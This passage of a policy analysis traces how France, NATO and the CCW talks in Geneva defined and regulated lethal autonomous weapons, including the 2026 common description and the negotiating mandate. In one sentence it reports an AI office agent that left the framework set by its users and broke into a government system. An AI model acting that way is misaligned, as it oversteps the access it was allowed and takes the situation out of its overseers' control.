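| 2016 paper | Mobile, unsupervised, no link with commanders | No ban for the time being |
| Position in Geneva, August 2019 | Can set or alter its own mission and kills without any human control | A declaration and a "normative framework" |
| Ethics opinion, 2021 (advice) | Can change its own rules and act without a commander's assessment | No use, manufacture or export by France |
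| Joint text, 2024 | Selects and attacks targets without further intervention | A ban on four kinds, rules for the others |

The four prohibited kinds are weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command; weapons that are inherently indiscriminate; weapons whose effects people cannot limit, anticipate and control as the law requires; and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. A weapon that fits any one of these descriptions is prohibited, whereas China would ban only weapons that meet all five of its conditions. The last three prohibitions restate existing law, so only the ban on full autonomy is new.

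For the permitted weapons, states would have to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of operations. France wants these rules in a new protocol to the CCW. According to its reply, control is sufficient if people make informed decisions about using the weapon and know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to apply force lawfully. Article 36 had demanded fairly similar information in 2013 under the name of meaningful human control, the phrase France had dismissed in 2016. But Article 36 wanted people to have this information for each attack, while France asks for it for the deployment and use of the weapon in general.

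A legal committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe uses the same two classes in a report, but its prohibition covers more weapons. The committee considers weapons unlawful if they select and kill targets without any *meaningful* human control. A drone might fail that test if its operator is watching 50 other drones at once, even though it would not be "completely outside" human control.

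### The position since 2024

France has kept to the 2024 position in its public diplomacy. In a working paper of November 2024, it argued that finishing the work under way in the CCW offered the best chance of an effective international framework. The ministry created AMIAD, an agency for defence AI, on 1 May 2024. The Comité d'éthique de la défense has since given an opinion on AI in the armed forces generally, with nine principles and twelve recommendations. The first principle limits France's resort to force to cases that respect international law, such as self-defence. The opinion's subject is broad enough to include software that recommends targets, which the committee had deliberately left out in 2021.

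French writers still use the distinction between SALA and SALIA to describe the policy. According to a report on battlefield robots from EGE, a Paris business school that specialises in economic warfare, the 2021 opinion consolidated the French position of rejecting SALA and allowing SALIA under strict conditions. According to the report, a robot has no military value if French forces cannot use it without legal risk, including prosecution at the International Criminal Court.

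As far as anyone can tell, the policy permits all the French programmes it affects. Software that advises a fighter pilot, one possible result of the Dassault and Thales work, is decision support and falls outside the 2021 opinion. An uncrewed escort aircraft that fired within limits set by its commander would be a SALIA. The navy's drones raise the same questions. In June 2025 FMES (2025), a strategic studies institute in Toulon, published an article on how to set limits for them that fit democratic values without naively letting rivals pull ahead. The article evidently concerned the conditions for SALIA, since no navy was proposing to build a ship that could change its own orders.

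### Is the forbidden class empty?

France can be criticised for banning something nobody wants, an objection that Jeangène Vilmer himself raised in 2021 and called legitimate. France had described full autonomy as militarily useless, and parliament's rapporteurs had found that the armed forces had no interest in it. The ethics committee said the French and military definitions referred to "an extreme level" with no human control, in systems that do not yet exist. On this view, the ban gives up nothing and makes the weapons that armies do want look moderate by comparison.

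Jeangène Vilmer replied that the committee had not meant to legitimise anything. He argued that autonomy is a matter of degree, so a debate that treats every weapon as either autonomous or not focuses on an extreme case, while the new category directs attention to the weapons that matter. Calling a weapon partially autonomous does not make it acceptable, because acceptability depends on the conditions.

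A second defence is that a line is easier to draw before anyone has a weapon to protect. According to the 2021 opinion, countries or terrorist groups could build SALA in the medium term. Such weapons have since begun to look less remote. In October 2026 Chinese state television reported that an office agent had got into a government system. The agent had left the framework its users set, and a weapon that did the same is roughly what the French want to forbid. To cover such a weapon, they would have to adjust the wording, because the 2021 definition covers machines programmed to change their rules, and nobody had programmed the agent to break in.

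The early line is therefore of some use, mainly against weapons that keep learning in the field and swarms that assign themselves new missions. It does much less to limit the gradual change Jeangène Vilmer described. A force could lengthen a drone's flight, widen its search area and add types of target year after year without bringing it any closer to rewriting its own rules. An outsider would also struggle to see when a weapon had crossed the line, since the difference would be in its software.

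The practical effect of the French policy therefore comes mostly from its conditions, which apply to weapons that exist. In this respect it is stronger than Britain's policy in 2017. Britain had also promised not to build a hypothetical weapon, but it had no comparable scheme for weapons that select their own targets. The French conditions are weaker than the American procedure in one respect, because the opinion is advice and none of its 25 guidelines specifies an official who must approve a SALIA before the forces buy it. Under the last guideline, the ministry should inform public authorities of the ethical issues in using such weapons, but it does not have to identify the weapons.

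## NATO: shared terms without a definition of autonomous weapons

At the start of 2019, NATO's three nuclear-armed members defined autonomous weapons differently. The United States meant weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention, Britain meant machines that understand what a commander wants, and France meant weapons with no link to their commanders. On 25 February that year, the alliance agreed on a definition of "autonomy" that all three could accept. It covers systems of any kind and does not mention weapons.

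### How NATO agrees a term

NATO began standardising its military vocabulary in 1954 because officers from different countries have to act on the same orders. A committee proposes a new term with a definition in English and French, the alliance's official languages. Several senior committees, each with its own field, report to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest body (Jones, 2011). The Military Committee's terminology board maintains the main military glossary.

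According to the preface to NATO's *Glossary of Terms and Definitions* (2019), every member state has approved the terms in it. Approved terms go into NATOTerm, an online database that has been the official reference since June 2015.

NATO bodies often obtain approval through a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless a member objects by a deadline. For example, in a letter about a new public affairs policy (NATO, 2019), the secretary general told the members' representatives on 24 January that he saw no need for discussion and would assume their approval unless he heard otherwise by 17:30 a week later.

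This procedure favours general wording, because any government can block a term that might embarrass it but has little reason to break the silence over mild doubts about a harmless one. A definition of an autonomous weapon could embarrass several governments, since campaigners and other states would ask which of those governments' weapons met it.

NATO's drafting rules also tend to make definitions more general. Under *AAP-77*, the alliance's terminology manual, a definition must fit in one sentence and describe only what a thing is. Neither the definition nor its notes may include policy, doctrine or procedures. Before writing a new definition, drafters must look for a usable one in NATO's own documents and the Oxford dictionary.

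These rules would exclude a requirement such as "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a policy, but they would allow a definition of an autonomous weapon. The core of the American definition is one sentence about what the weapon does. The manual also lets drafters define a thing by what it lacks when the absence is essential, as the absence of human intervention is here. The need for consensus therefore probably explains the lack of a NATO definition better than the drafting rules do.

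### "Autonomous" and "automated"

Haider and Catarrasi (2016) pointed out in *Future Unmanned System Technologies* that NATO's glossary at the time defined neither autonomy nor autonomous weapons. They found only a passing reference to autonomous munitions, in the entry for a device that delays the arming of a mine.

The glossary had an older entry, from 1973, for "autonomous operation", in which a unit's commander takes full responsibility for controlling the weapons and engaging hostile targets, either on orders or because all communications have failed. An air-defence battery cut off from headquarters operates autonomously in this sense because a person there decides alone. In the 2019 edition, this entry comes directly before the new one for "autonomy", which mentions no commander. It defines autonomy as a system's ability to function "without outside intervention", within the limits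 of its programming and in accordance with desired goals, based on acquired knowledge and "an evolving situational awareness".

NATO's 2019 glossary does not define automated or autonomous systems, but *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) quotes NATO definitions of both. Under these definitions, an automated system responds to inputs by following predetermined rules, so its outcome is predictable. An autonomous system "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals" within defined parameters, drawing on acquired knowledge and situational awareness, and its course of action is "optimal but potentially unpredictable".

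Unlike the old British definition, NATO's does not require an autonomous machine to understand a commander's intent. A program that has learned to recognise tanks from photographs fitted neither British category. Under NATO's definition, it can be an autonomous system if it also acts on what it recognises, because its knowledge is acquired and nobody can fully predict its output.

But NATO's definition of an autonomous system also leaves out "without outside intervention", the part of the 2019 wording closest to the American test. Suppose a drone plans its own route to a bridge that a pilot has chosen, avoids storms and air defences on the way, and then waits for permission to fire. It could be an autonomous system under NATO's definition, but it would not be an autonomous weapon under American policy, because a person selects the target and approves the shot.

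Taddeo and Blanchard accept that NATO was defining systems in general, but find the wording too generic even for that purpose. "Desired goals" might mean a government's political aims or the task of a single machine. "Situational awareness" might mean knowledge of the immediate surroundings or of the whole campaign.

A flyer by the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-linked research centre in Germany, shows how broad a technical definition of autonomy can be. A car's navigation system needs only an address from the driver to choose a route and change it if there is a traffic jam. This makes it technically autonomous, though people would not usually call it that. The centre was concerned that most people understand "autonomous" in its philosophical sense, which affects the weapons they are willing to accept.

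Meeting either NATO definition creates no obligations, so an ally that buys an "autonomous system" does not have to provide the alliance with a review, a test or an explanation. The preface to the 2019 glossary states that its definitions "do not establish or modify NATO policy and doctrine", and NATO (2021) repeated this for a later edition.

### Scales of autonomy

Before NATO had these definitions, its researchers mostly treated autonomy as a matter of degree. MCDC's *Autonomy in Defence Systems*, a multinational study from 2013 and 2014 led by a NATO command, described autonomy as the extent to which a system or one of its functions can operate with varying levels of human oversight. It contrasted autonomy with automatic functioning, which needs fixed inputs, rules and outputs. In 2016 Haider and Catarrasi proposed tiers that allies could use to agree where automation ends and autonomy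 begins.

A JAPCC article on uncrewed vehicles, based partly on a 2014 NATO symposium, also discussed older scales. One comes from NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2004), which a group of US federal agencies developed. It rates a vehicle on three axes: mission complexity, environmental difficulty, and independence from an operator.

Such a scale helps engineers compare vehicles, but it is a poor guide to which weapons need special approval. A drone that spends a day mapping a forest by itself could score higher than a ship's automatic gun, even though only the gun can kill anyone, because a forest is a harder environment than open sky.

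Haider and Catarrasi also reported a common understanding within NATO that autonomous capabilities should not go into lethal weapons. They named two weapons that came close, the Phalanx gun and Skyshield, a German-made air-defence gun. Once the crew switches on the automatic mode, both can fire within seconds of detecting a target. The understanding can't have been very firm, because the American directive had classed such supervised guns as autonomous weapons since 2012 and let officials approve other autonomous weapons.

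### The principles of 2021

In October 2021 NATO adopted its first strategy on artificial intelligence, in which the alliance and its members committed to six principles for the AI they develop or consider deploying. The principles cover every type of AI application, including software that recommends targets, which the American directive on autonomous weapons leaves out.

NATO's principle on responsibility and accountability is the one most relevant to weapons. In it, NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in developing and using AI, and for "clear human responsibility", so that someone can be held to account.

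Much of this is American wording. The Pentagon adopted five principles in February 2020 and repeated them in its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. *NATO and US DoD AI Strategies Align with Over 80 International Declarations*, a trade press article from OODA Loop, described NATO's version as mirroring the Pentagon's. The two sets compare as follows.

| Subject | United States, 2020 | NATO, 2021 |
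|---|---|---|
| Law | No separate principle | National and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law |
| Responsibility | Personnel "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible | AI is developed and used with "appropriate levels of judgment and care"; human responsibility applies |
| Bias | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | The same, and also in data sets |
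| Understanding | Relevant personnel understand the technology; methods can be audited | AI is "appropriately understandable and transparent"; NATO or national checks |
| Reliability | Defined uses, with testing throughout the system's life | Nearly the same, with NATO or national certification |
| Control | People can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways | Adds "appropriate human-machine interaction"; disengagement and deactivation are examples |

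The most important difference is in the row on responsibility. In the American sentence, the department's personnel exercise the judgment. NATO's sentence doesn't specify who exercises it, and uses the word "human" only for responsibility. The drafters surely meant human judgment, since software cannot take care in any ordinary sense. But read literally, the principle requires a person to answer for an attack without requiring that a person think about it beforehand.

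Neither sentence mentions force. The Pentagon didn't need to, because its directive separately requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise human judgment "over the use of force". NATO adopted the general American principle, but its strategy has no such rule for weapons.

NATO's principle on control, "Governability", comes closer to a limit on weapons. A system must allow people to detect unintended consequences and to take steps, such as deactivation, if it behaves in unintended ways. For a radar-hunting drone that uses AI, the principle might require a timer or a self-destruct mechanism. It would not clearly require a radio link, because deactivation is only one example of a suitable step.

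NATO called the principles a baseline, noted that some allies already had their own, and said that they do not affect or supersede existing national or international commitments. No member had to change its weapons policy to accept the principles, which helps explain why all of them agreed. The principles probably mattered most to smaller allies that had not yet written their own.

### Leaving weapons to Geneva

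In *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*, Steven Hill, NATO's legal adviser until February 2020, suggested several reasons for the alliance's silence on autonomous weapons. Allies may not have wanted to duplicate the talks in Geneva, but he thought the more likely reason was that current and foreseeable technology pointed to more routine uses, such as sorting surveillance data and defending networks. He also mentioned a reluctance to take positions that might hold back innovation or disadvantage those who obey the rules.

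His preferred explanation was reasonable in 2020 but is much weaker now that drones carry out most strike missions in Ukraine. The other two explanations still hold, and the British government used the last one in 2024 when it refused to adopt a definition.

In October 2022 NATO (2022) published a summary of its Autonomy Implementation Plan. One of the plan's intended outcomes was for allies to develop "a shared understanding and characterisation of autonomous systems". The members had agreed on a definition of autonomy more than three years earlier, but they still regarded a common understanding of autonomous systems as unfinished work.

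In the summary's one paragraph on lethal autonomous weapons, NATO pledged to align with the guiding principles that states had endorsed in Geneva in 2019. Under those principles, humanitarian law applies fully to such weapons, and the CCW is an appropriate forum for discussing them. This returned the question to talks in which NATO members disagreed. France had proposed that states give up fully autonomous weapons, while the United States opposed a new treaty.

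The rest of the plan is mostly about getting autonomous systems into service. Allies should be able to deploy them together, manage "different levels of autonomy" and test them regularly in exercises. The plan also aims for public trust, warns that rivals may use disinformation to spread distrust of such systems, and includes a section on "green autonomy". On the same day, NATO (2022) announced a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, a forum for allies that helps put the six principles into practice. Its role is more advisory than that of the American senior review.

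NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024. The new text calls it vital to use technologies such as generative AI as soon as possible, where they apply. It promises more standards, assessment templates and review processes, along with a network of test centres, and lists accountability when people and machines work together as a growing concern. It keeps the names of the six principles and does not mention autonomous weapons.

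### Shared targeting software

In March 2025 NATO's communications agency bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, AI software that the American military uses for targeting and managing battles. The agency bought it for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations. NATO's military headquarters announced the purchase that April and said it had taken only six months from setting out the requirement.

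Maven helps staff combine intelligence, find possible targets and plan, but people decide what to attack. Software of this kind falls outside the American directive and the French ethics opinion of 2021. NATO's principles apply to it because they cover AI in general.

But they give an officer using it little practical help. "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" could mean checking each recommended target against other evidence or trusting software that has passed its tests. American, French and British officers working together could each have different national guidance on this.

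### Whose rules apply

NATO expects each state in a joint operation to act "lawfully within the legal framework applicable to them", as Peter Olson explained in a 2014 essay that Hill cites. It does not impose one set of legal rules on the operation. An officer therefore remains bound by national law and national rules of engagement even when the commander, the software and the aircraft belong to other countries.

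A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical case in which an allied country's AI tool recommends a target to an Australian officer, with a confidence score of 0.94. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, and the intelligence comes from 16 hours of work by allied staff the officer has never met. A legal adviser from each country is on the radio. The officer asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" No written procedure covers this, so the officer makes one up and authorises the strike.

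Australia is not a NATO member, but its officers fight beside NATO forces and face the same difficulty. The officer answers to Australian law, but according to the article, Australian commanders working with partners in practice use whichever standard the partner has built into the tool. The officer can refuse a target, but the partner has already decided what data the software was trained on and how it scores a match. The article suggests that the legal adviser should ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful, and whether Australian rules permit the strike regardless of the partner's standard.

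Suppose that a French general commands a NATO force that includes an American unit with drones that circle and attack any radar they find. American policy classes the drone as autonomous, and it has passed senior review. French policy can class it as partially autonomous if commanders limit the mission's targets, area and duration. British planners on the general's staff have no label for it but must make sure that human involvement suits the context. All three can work with the drone if the general sets the limits that French policy requires, but NATO's own definition of an autonomous system does not help with setting them.

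The arrangement stops working if the American unit has a drone that can change its own targeting rules in flight. Senior Pentagon officials could approve such a weapon, but France has renounced its use. It is unclear whether a French general who orders the Americans to launch the drone is "using" it.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions had to address a similar question, because Britain and France joined it and the United States did not. Its members may take part in operations with countries that use cluster munitions, but may not expressly request cluster munitions when they alone choose the munition. No treaty sets such a rule for autonomous weapons. The general could ask the Americans to destroy the radars and let them choose the weapon, and they could then use the drone despite the French prohibition.

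## The Geneva talks: drafting a common description

A rule on whether one ally may ask another to use a forbidden weapon would have to come from a treaty, most likely the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. On 4 September 2026, a CCW group of government experts adopted a common description of a lethal autonomous weapon. The United States, the United Kingdom, China and France all accepted it, although their own texts had differed for years. Eleven weeks later, the treaty's members could not agree on whether rules for these weapons should be legally binding.

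### From informal meetings to a draft

Experts met informally once a year from 2014 to 2016 and compared views without drafting a common text. At the end of 2016 the CCW's members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017.

In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had written, none of which describes an autonomous weapon. Under the principles, the law of armed conflict applies fully to these weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. On the human role in the use of force, states agreed only that "human-machine interaction", which can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that weapons comply with the law. The phrase was acceptable both to governments that wanted human control and to those that preferred to speak of judgment,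 because it committed them to neither.

The group's 2023 report was more practical, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It said that states should limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration and scope of its operations, train its operators, and not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with the law. The experts' only agreement on how to describe the weapon was that it was crucial to consider how the technology might develop.

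Later that year the CCW's members told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An instrument can be a binding protocol or a voluntary declaration, so the experts could draft for three years without deciding whether the rules would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it until September 2026.

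### How one state can block a definition

A CCW text passes only if no member objects, so any one of the treaty's 128 members (by 2026) could block a definition. Løvold (2026), who reports on the laws of war, writes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that this practice gives obstructive states a de facto veto and tends to produce weak outcomes or none. The CCW's most recent protocol dates from 2003.

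A government can block a definition without showing that it is wrong, either by calling it premature or by accepting it only in exchange for something else. In den Bosch's drafts included the rule that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A government content with the description of the weapon could therefore withhold its agreement until others softened the rules on human control. The rule also made a broad description safer to accept provisionally, because a government could wait to see what duties went with it.

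The veto can affect the text even when no state uses it. Under the draft of December 2025, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), in den Bosch told the group on 3 September 2026 that he had deleted this paragraph. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he thought that "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. The remaining prohibitions were mainly on using such weapons, which was as far as China had been willing to go in 2018.

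Article 36, the group that proposed meaningful human control, wanted to move the talks to a forum where nobody could block progress. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) called for a binding instrument from such a forum and pointed to interest in the subject at the UN General Assembly. The Assembly decides by vote, so a majority could start negotiations there. But governments that voted against could refuse to join the treaty, and in 2026 those governments included the United States, Russia and Israel.

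### What the machine does

The drafts, which In den Bosch issued as chair, show how the description developed but not which governments asked for each change.

| Draft | What the machine can do | Whose intervention is absent | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Select and engage a target after activation | A person's | The description does not prejudge other options |
| Mid-2025 | Select and engage, as an "integrated combination" of weapons and components | A human user's | Wording on loss of life |
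| December 2025 | Identify, select and engage, as a "functionally integrated combination" | A human operator's | Setting target parameters does not exclude a weapon, nor does non-lethal use |
| September 2026 | "Is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging | A person's | Choosing a class of targets does not exclude a weapon, but choosing a specific group can |

The Pentagon used the phrase "select and engage" in 2012. The British policy of 2022 covers weapons that "identify, select and attack", and seven European states, including France, submitted a joint text in 2024 that also began its list with "identify".

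The word "identify" was one of the most disputed points at the September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. It had been in an earlier draft, but in den Bosch had removed it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists revised descriptions of the weapon on 3 and 4 September and a note from the chair on its critical functions on 5 September. By December, in den Bosch had restored the word.

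The word "identify" matters because each function on a list connected by "and" is another condition for a weapon to meet. If a machine must identify its target as well as select and engage it, a manufacturer could argue that its engineers did the identifying when they stored an enemy radar's signal pattern in a drone's memory. On that argument, the description would no longer cover most weapons that search for targets. In den Bosch therefore paired "identify" with a clause under which a weapon still counts if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports both changes together.

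He also replaced "user" with "operator" and added "functionally" before "integrated". The second change may matter more, because it suggests that the parts of a weapon system do not have to be in one machine. A drone and a distant computer that chooses its targets could be a single autonomous weapon if they work as one. The Washington research institute CSIS proposed something close to this for the American directive. Software that recommends targets to an officer would still fall outside the description if the officer approves each one, because a person then intervenes in the selection.

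The December draft also specifies that human intervention must be absent "in the execution of these tasks". A drone that a pilot had steered all day would still count as an autonomous weapon if it could then find and attack a target by itself.

### Capability and chosen targets

On the afternoon of 4 September 2026, before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch read into the record what the members understood the description to mean. According to a United Nations transcript produced by speech recognition, he explained that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, so it depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or the purpose for which engineers designed it. He added that the group had considered proposals based on purpose or function but had not adopted them.

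The choice departs from the Pentagon's definition of semi-autonomous weapons, which depends on intention. A capability test is easier for outsiders to check than one based on intention, but the British government had criticised this kind of test in 2024 for ignoring the controls that people place on a weapon.

In den Bosch then clarified the phrase "specific group of targets" at the request of delegations. It means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system is still a lethal autonomous weapon.

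The Pentagon made almost the same distinction in its 2023 glossary, with a formation of tanks as an example. The similarity suggests American influence on the wording, although in den Bosch did not name the delegations that had asked about it.

The two parts of his explanation are hard to reconcile. A missile that can search for any warship can select targets by itself, so it meets the capability test. If a crew sends it against one flotilla it has identified, the clause on specific groups seems to exclude the missile, at least for that attack. That would bring intention back into the definition after the group had rejected it. In den Bosch said only that the sentences should be read "together and consistently".

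His explanation may also carry less weight than the report because he gave it orally. Türkiye put on record its view that the description is only descriptive and does not prejudge later understandings.

### The word "lethal"

The CCW's members chose the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in 2013 without defining it. Taken literally, "lethal" would exclude many weapons that armed forces own, such as guns that only shoot down missiles and drones that attack unmanned radars.

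The chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept the word "lethal" but removed most of its effect. Under his December 2025 draft, a weapon fits the description even if people can use it without killing anyone, for example to injure or to destroy objects. He explained in September 2026 that a system with the described capability is covered whenever anyone uses it.

The common description keeps little of the Chinese definition. China required human control to be absent throughout the task, while the common description requires only that nobody intervenes as the machine identifies, selects and engages a target. It also omits China's conditions on termination, indiscriminate effect and learning, so a weapon that people can switch off, that never learns and that attacks only tanks can still meet it. Yet China joined the consensus and welcomed the report the following week, according to the transcript in the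 United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. China has not publicly withdrawn its five conditions, but it has accepted a much wider description for the purposes of the Geneva talks.

The British position changed more abruptly. In February 2024 the government refused to adopt a definition at home because campaigners and some states would treat it as the starting point for a treaty. In September 2026 its delegate said it "warmly welcomes" a report containing a definition that many governments wanted to use in that way. British officials can argue that the report is not binding, but welcoming it weakens their claim that defining these weapons is itself a danger.

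### Control, judgment or both

The December 2025 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for the human role, combining the British adjective, the American preference for judgment and the campaigners' demand for control. The word "meaningful" no longer appeared. During the September 2026 session, a side event on UNODA's programme had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

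Under the draft, states need this judgment and control to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law, as they already must. A government could therefore argue that if an attack was lawful, the human judgment and control must have been sufficient. Article 36 had wanted more in 2013, since it asked what the operator knew about each attack, whether or not the attack turned out to be lawful.

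The draft's more useful content is its list of measures that states "should" take:

- Operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessment of the legal obligations.
- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time.
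- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or fit it with a mechanism that destroys or disables it.
- Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Most of these measures have national precedents. The Pentagon has required limits on time and area since 2023, and France has long objected to weapons that alter their own missions. The deactivation measure is looser than China's 2022 description of an acceptable weapon, which people must be able to suspend at any time. A drone with no radio link and a timer that makes it crash could satisfy the Geneva draft but not China's description.

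By the end of the talks the order of the words had apparently changed. In the transcripts, Türkiye's delegate refers to "control and human judgment" on 4 September and uses the same order a week later in den Bosch. "Human" describes both nouns in the December phrase but only "judgment" in the later one, so a determined lawyer could argue that software may do the controlling. NATO's AI principles are similarly unclear about who exercises judgment. The new order would suit the United States, which has resisted the term "human control" since at least 2016, but the transcripts do not show who proposed the change.

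Governments also attached different meanings to the phrase on human control. Türkiye stated that references to control and judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide the specific forms and methods of control. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, asks in its subtitle whether the group had reached "Consensus Without Agreement". That description fits the phrase on human control better than it fits the definition of the weapon.

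### Prohibitions that restate the law

The December draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that nobody can use in compliance with the law of armed conflict. It also prohibited attacks on civilians, and the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. All of this is already illegal with any weapon. The draft left out the one new prohibition in the 2024 text by France and six other European states, which covered weapons operating completely outside human control.

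The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted prohibitions that went beyond existing law. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), it called the latest draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but asked states to add a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. The ICRC had difficulty imagining realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of breaking the law, for instance by killing wounded or surrendering soldiers.

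The ICRC also objected that the drafters had removed a limit on targets. Earlier drafts restricted the weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become legitimate targets only through their use, and they can stop being targets. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. A machine programmed to attack the bus may not detect the change. The limit was gone by July 2026, so states had already weakened the text before the final week of talks.

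### The last two days

On Thursday 3 September most of the delegations that spoke were ready to accept the chair's revised draft. South Korea's delegate thought the group had reached its goal, and France could "live with this text as it stands". Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward and warned against further deletions. Russia called it a step in the right direction but said some points still needed refining. The American delegate agreed that the draft struck a workable balance between prohibitions and regulation and was a sound basis for further talks. He thought the main remaining work was a "technical exercise" of stating the law accurately, which was delicate because the group's members are party to different treaties.

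In den Bosch moved the paragraphs on human judgment and control to an informal meeting that evening, and held no formal session on Friday morning. That afternoon he "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and called the delegates back for 7.30 p.m. Reuters reported the same day that opposition from the United States and Russia had put an agreement in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The group adopted its report that night.

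Three weeks later the Washington Post, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, reported what had been given up to reach the agreement. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary by the Indian news agency IANS, says the United States and Russia forced the removal of key safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. The Chinese state agency Xinhua listed two other deletions from the Post's report: a requirement that the weapons function predictably and reliably, and a reference to ethical considerations. The United States and Russia each brought roughly ten lawyers to a closed meeting, after the UN's cameras had been turned off and civil society observers had left, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

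The earlier drafts and the public record support most of this account. According to the ICRC, the July draft required adequate predictability and reliability, and the December draft called for "due regard for ethical considerations". At the preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate complained that "a few delegations" had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed.

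The report that human review was dropped should be treated with caution. The December draft does not require people to check every target before the weapon fires, although headlines implied that such a rule had existed. It asks for a person to assess the legal obligations, especially the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets, and lists this among the measures that states "should" take. A stronger clause may have entered the drafts during 2026, but in August the ICRC did not mention one among the provisions it most wanted to keep.

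A rule that a person must approve each target would also have conflicted with the definition, because a weapon that attacks only after approval does not select targets by itself. The rule would in effect have banned all the weapons that the rest of the text regulates. The deleted clause more likely concerned a review before the mission or a check where circumstances allowed one. Its deletion still matters because the list of measures was the most specific part of the text.

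In Geneva, the United States was resisting some requirements that its own policy contains. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires reliable systems and realistic testing, although the president ordered a revision of it in June 2026. The Pentagon can amend or waive its own directive, and the American delegate's comments on Thursday suggest that Washington did not want other states to present the same requirements as law. That concern is a better explanation for wanting to reword the clauses than for wanting to delete them.

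Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the final report did not reflect all the progress states had made but was enough to begin negotiating a treaty.

### Two years to write rules of unknown force

Support for a treaty had been growing for a year. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement read out by Brazil that the rolling text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and that they were ready to negotiate within the CCW. The written version, *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025), welcomed the draft's division between prohibited and restricted weapons and a "growing convergence" on human judgement and control. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported negotiating on the basis of the group's work, according to Automated Decision Research.

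The UN General Assembly added political pressure. In December 2023 it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Løvold reports that the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

The decision lay with the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Seven countries from different regions had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee responsible, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing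 to a treaty* (November 2026).

On 21 November, a day after the conference was due to end, the members agreed that experts would have two years to draw up international rules. Like the 2023 mandate, the agreement left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The Science Diplomat presented this as an advance, while JURIST reported it as falling short of a treaty mandate. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have a deadline and a task beyond discussion, but their mandate does not require a treaty.

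Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thought the group might fail to agree on either the definition or human control, and that treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026. The group did agree on a definition, but she was right about the treaty negotiations.

States have therefore converged on what an autonomous weapon is, at least for these talks. Britain, France and China once defined the term so narrowly that no existing weapon qualified. All three have now accepted a description that is close to the American one and covers weapons already in service.

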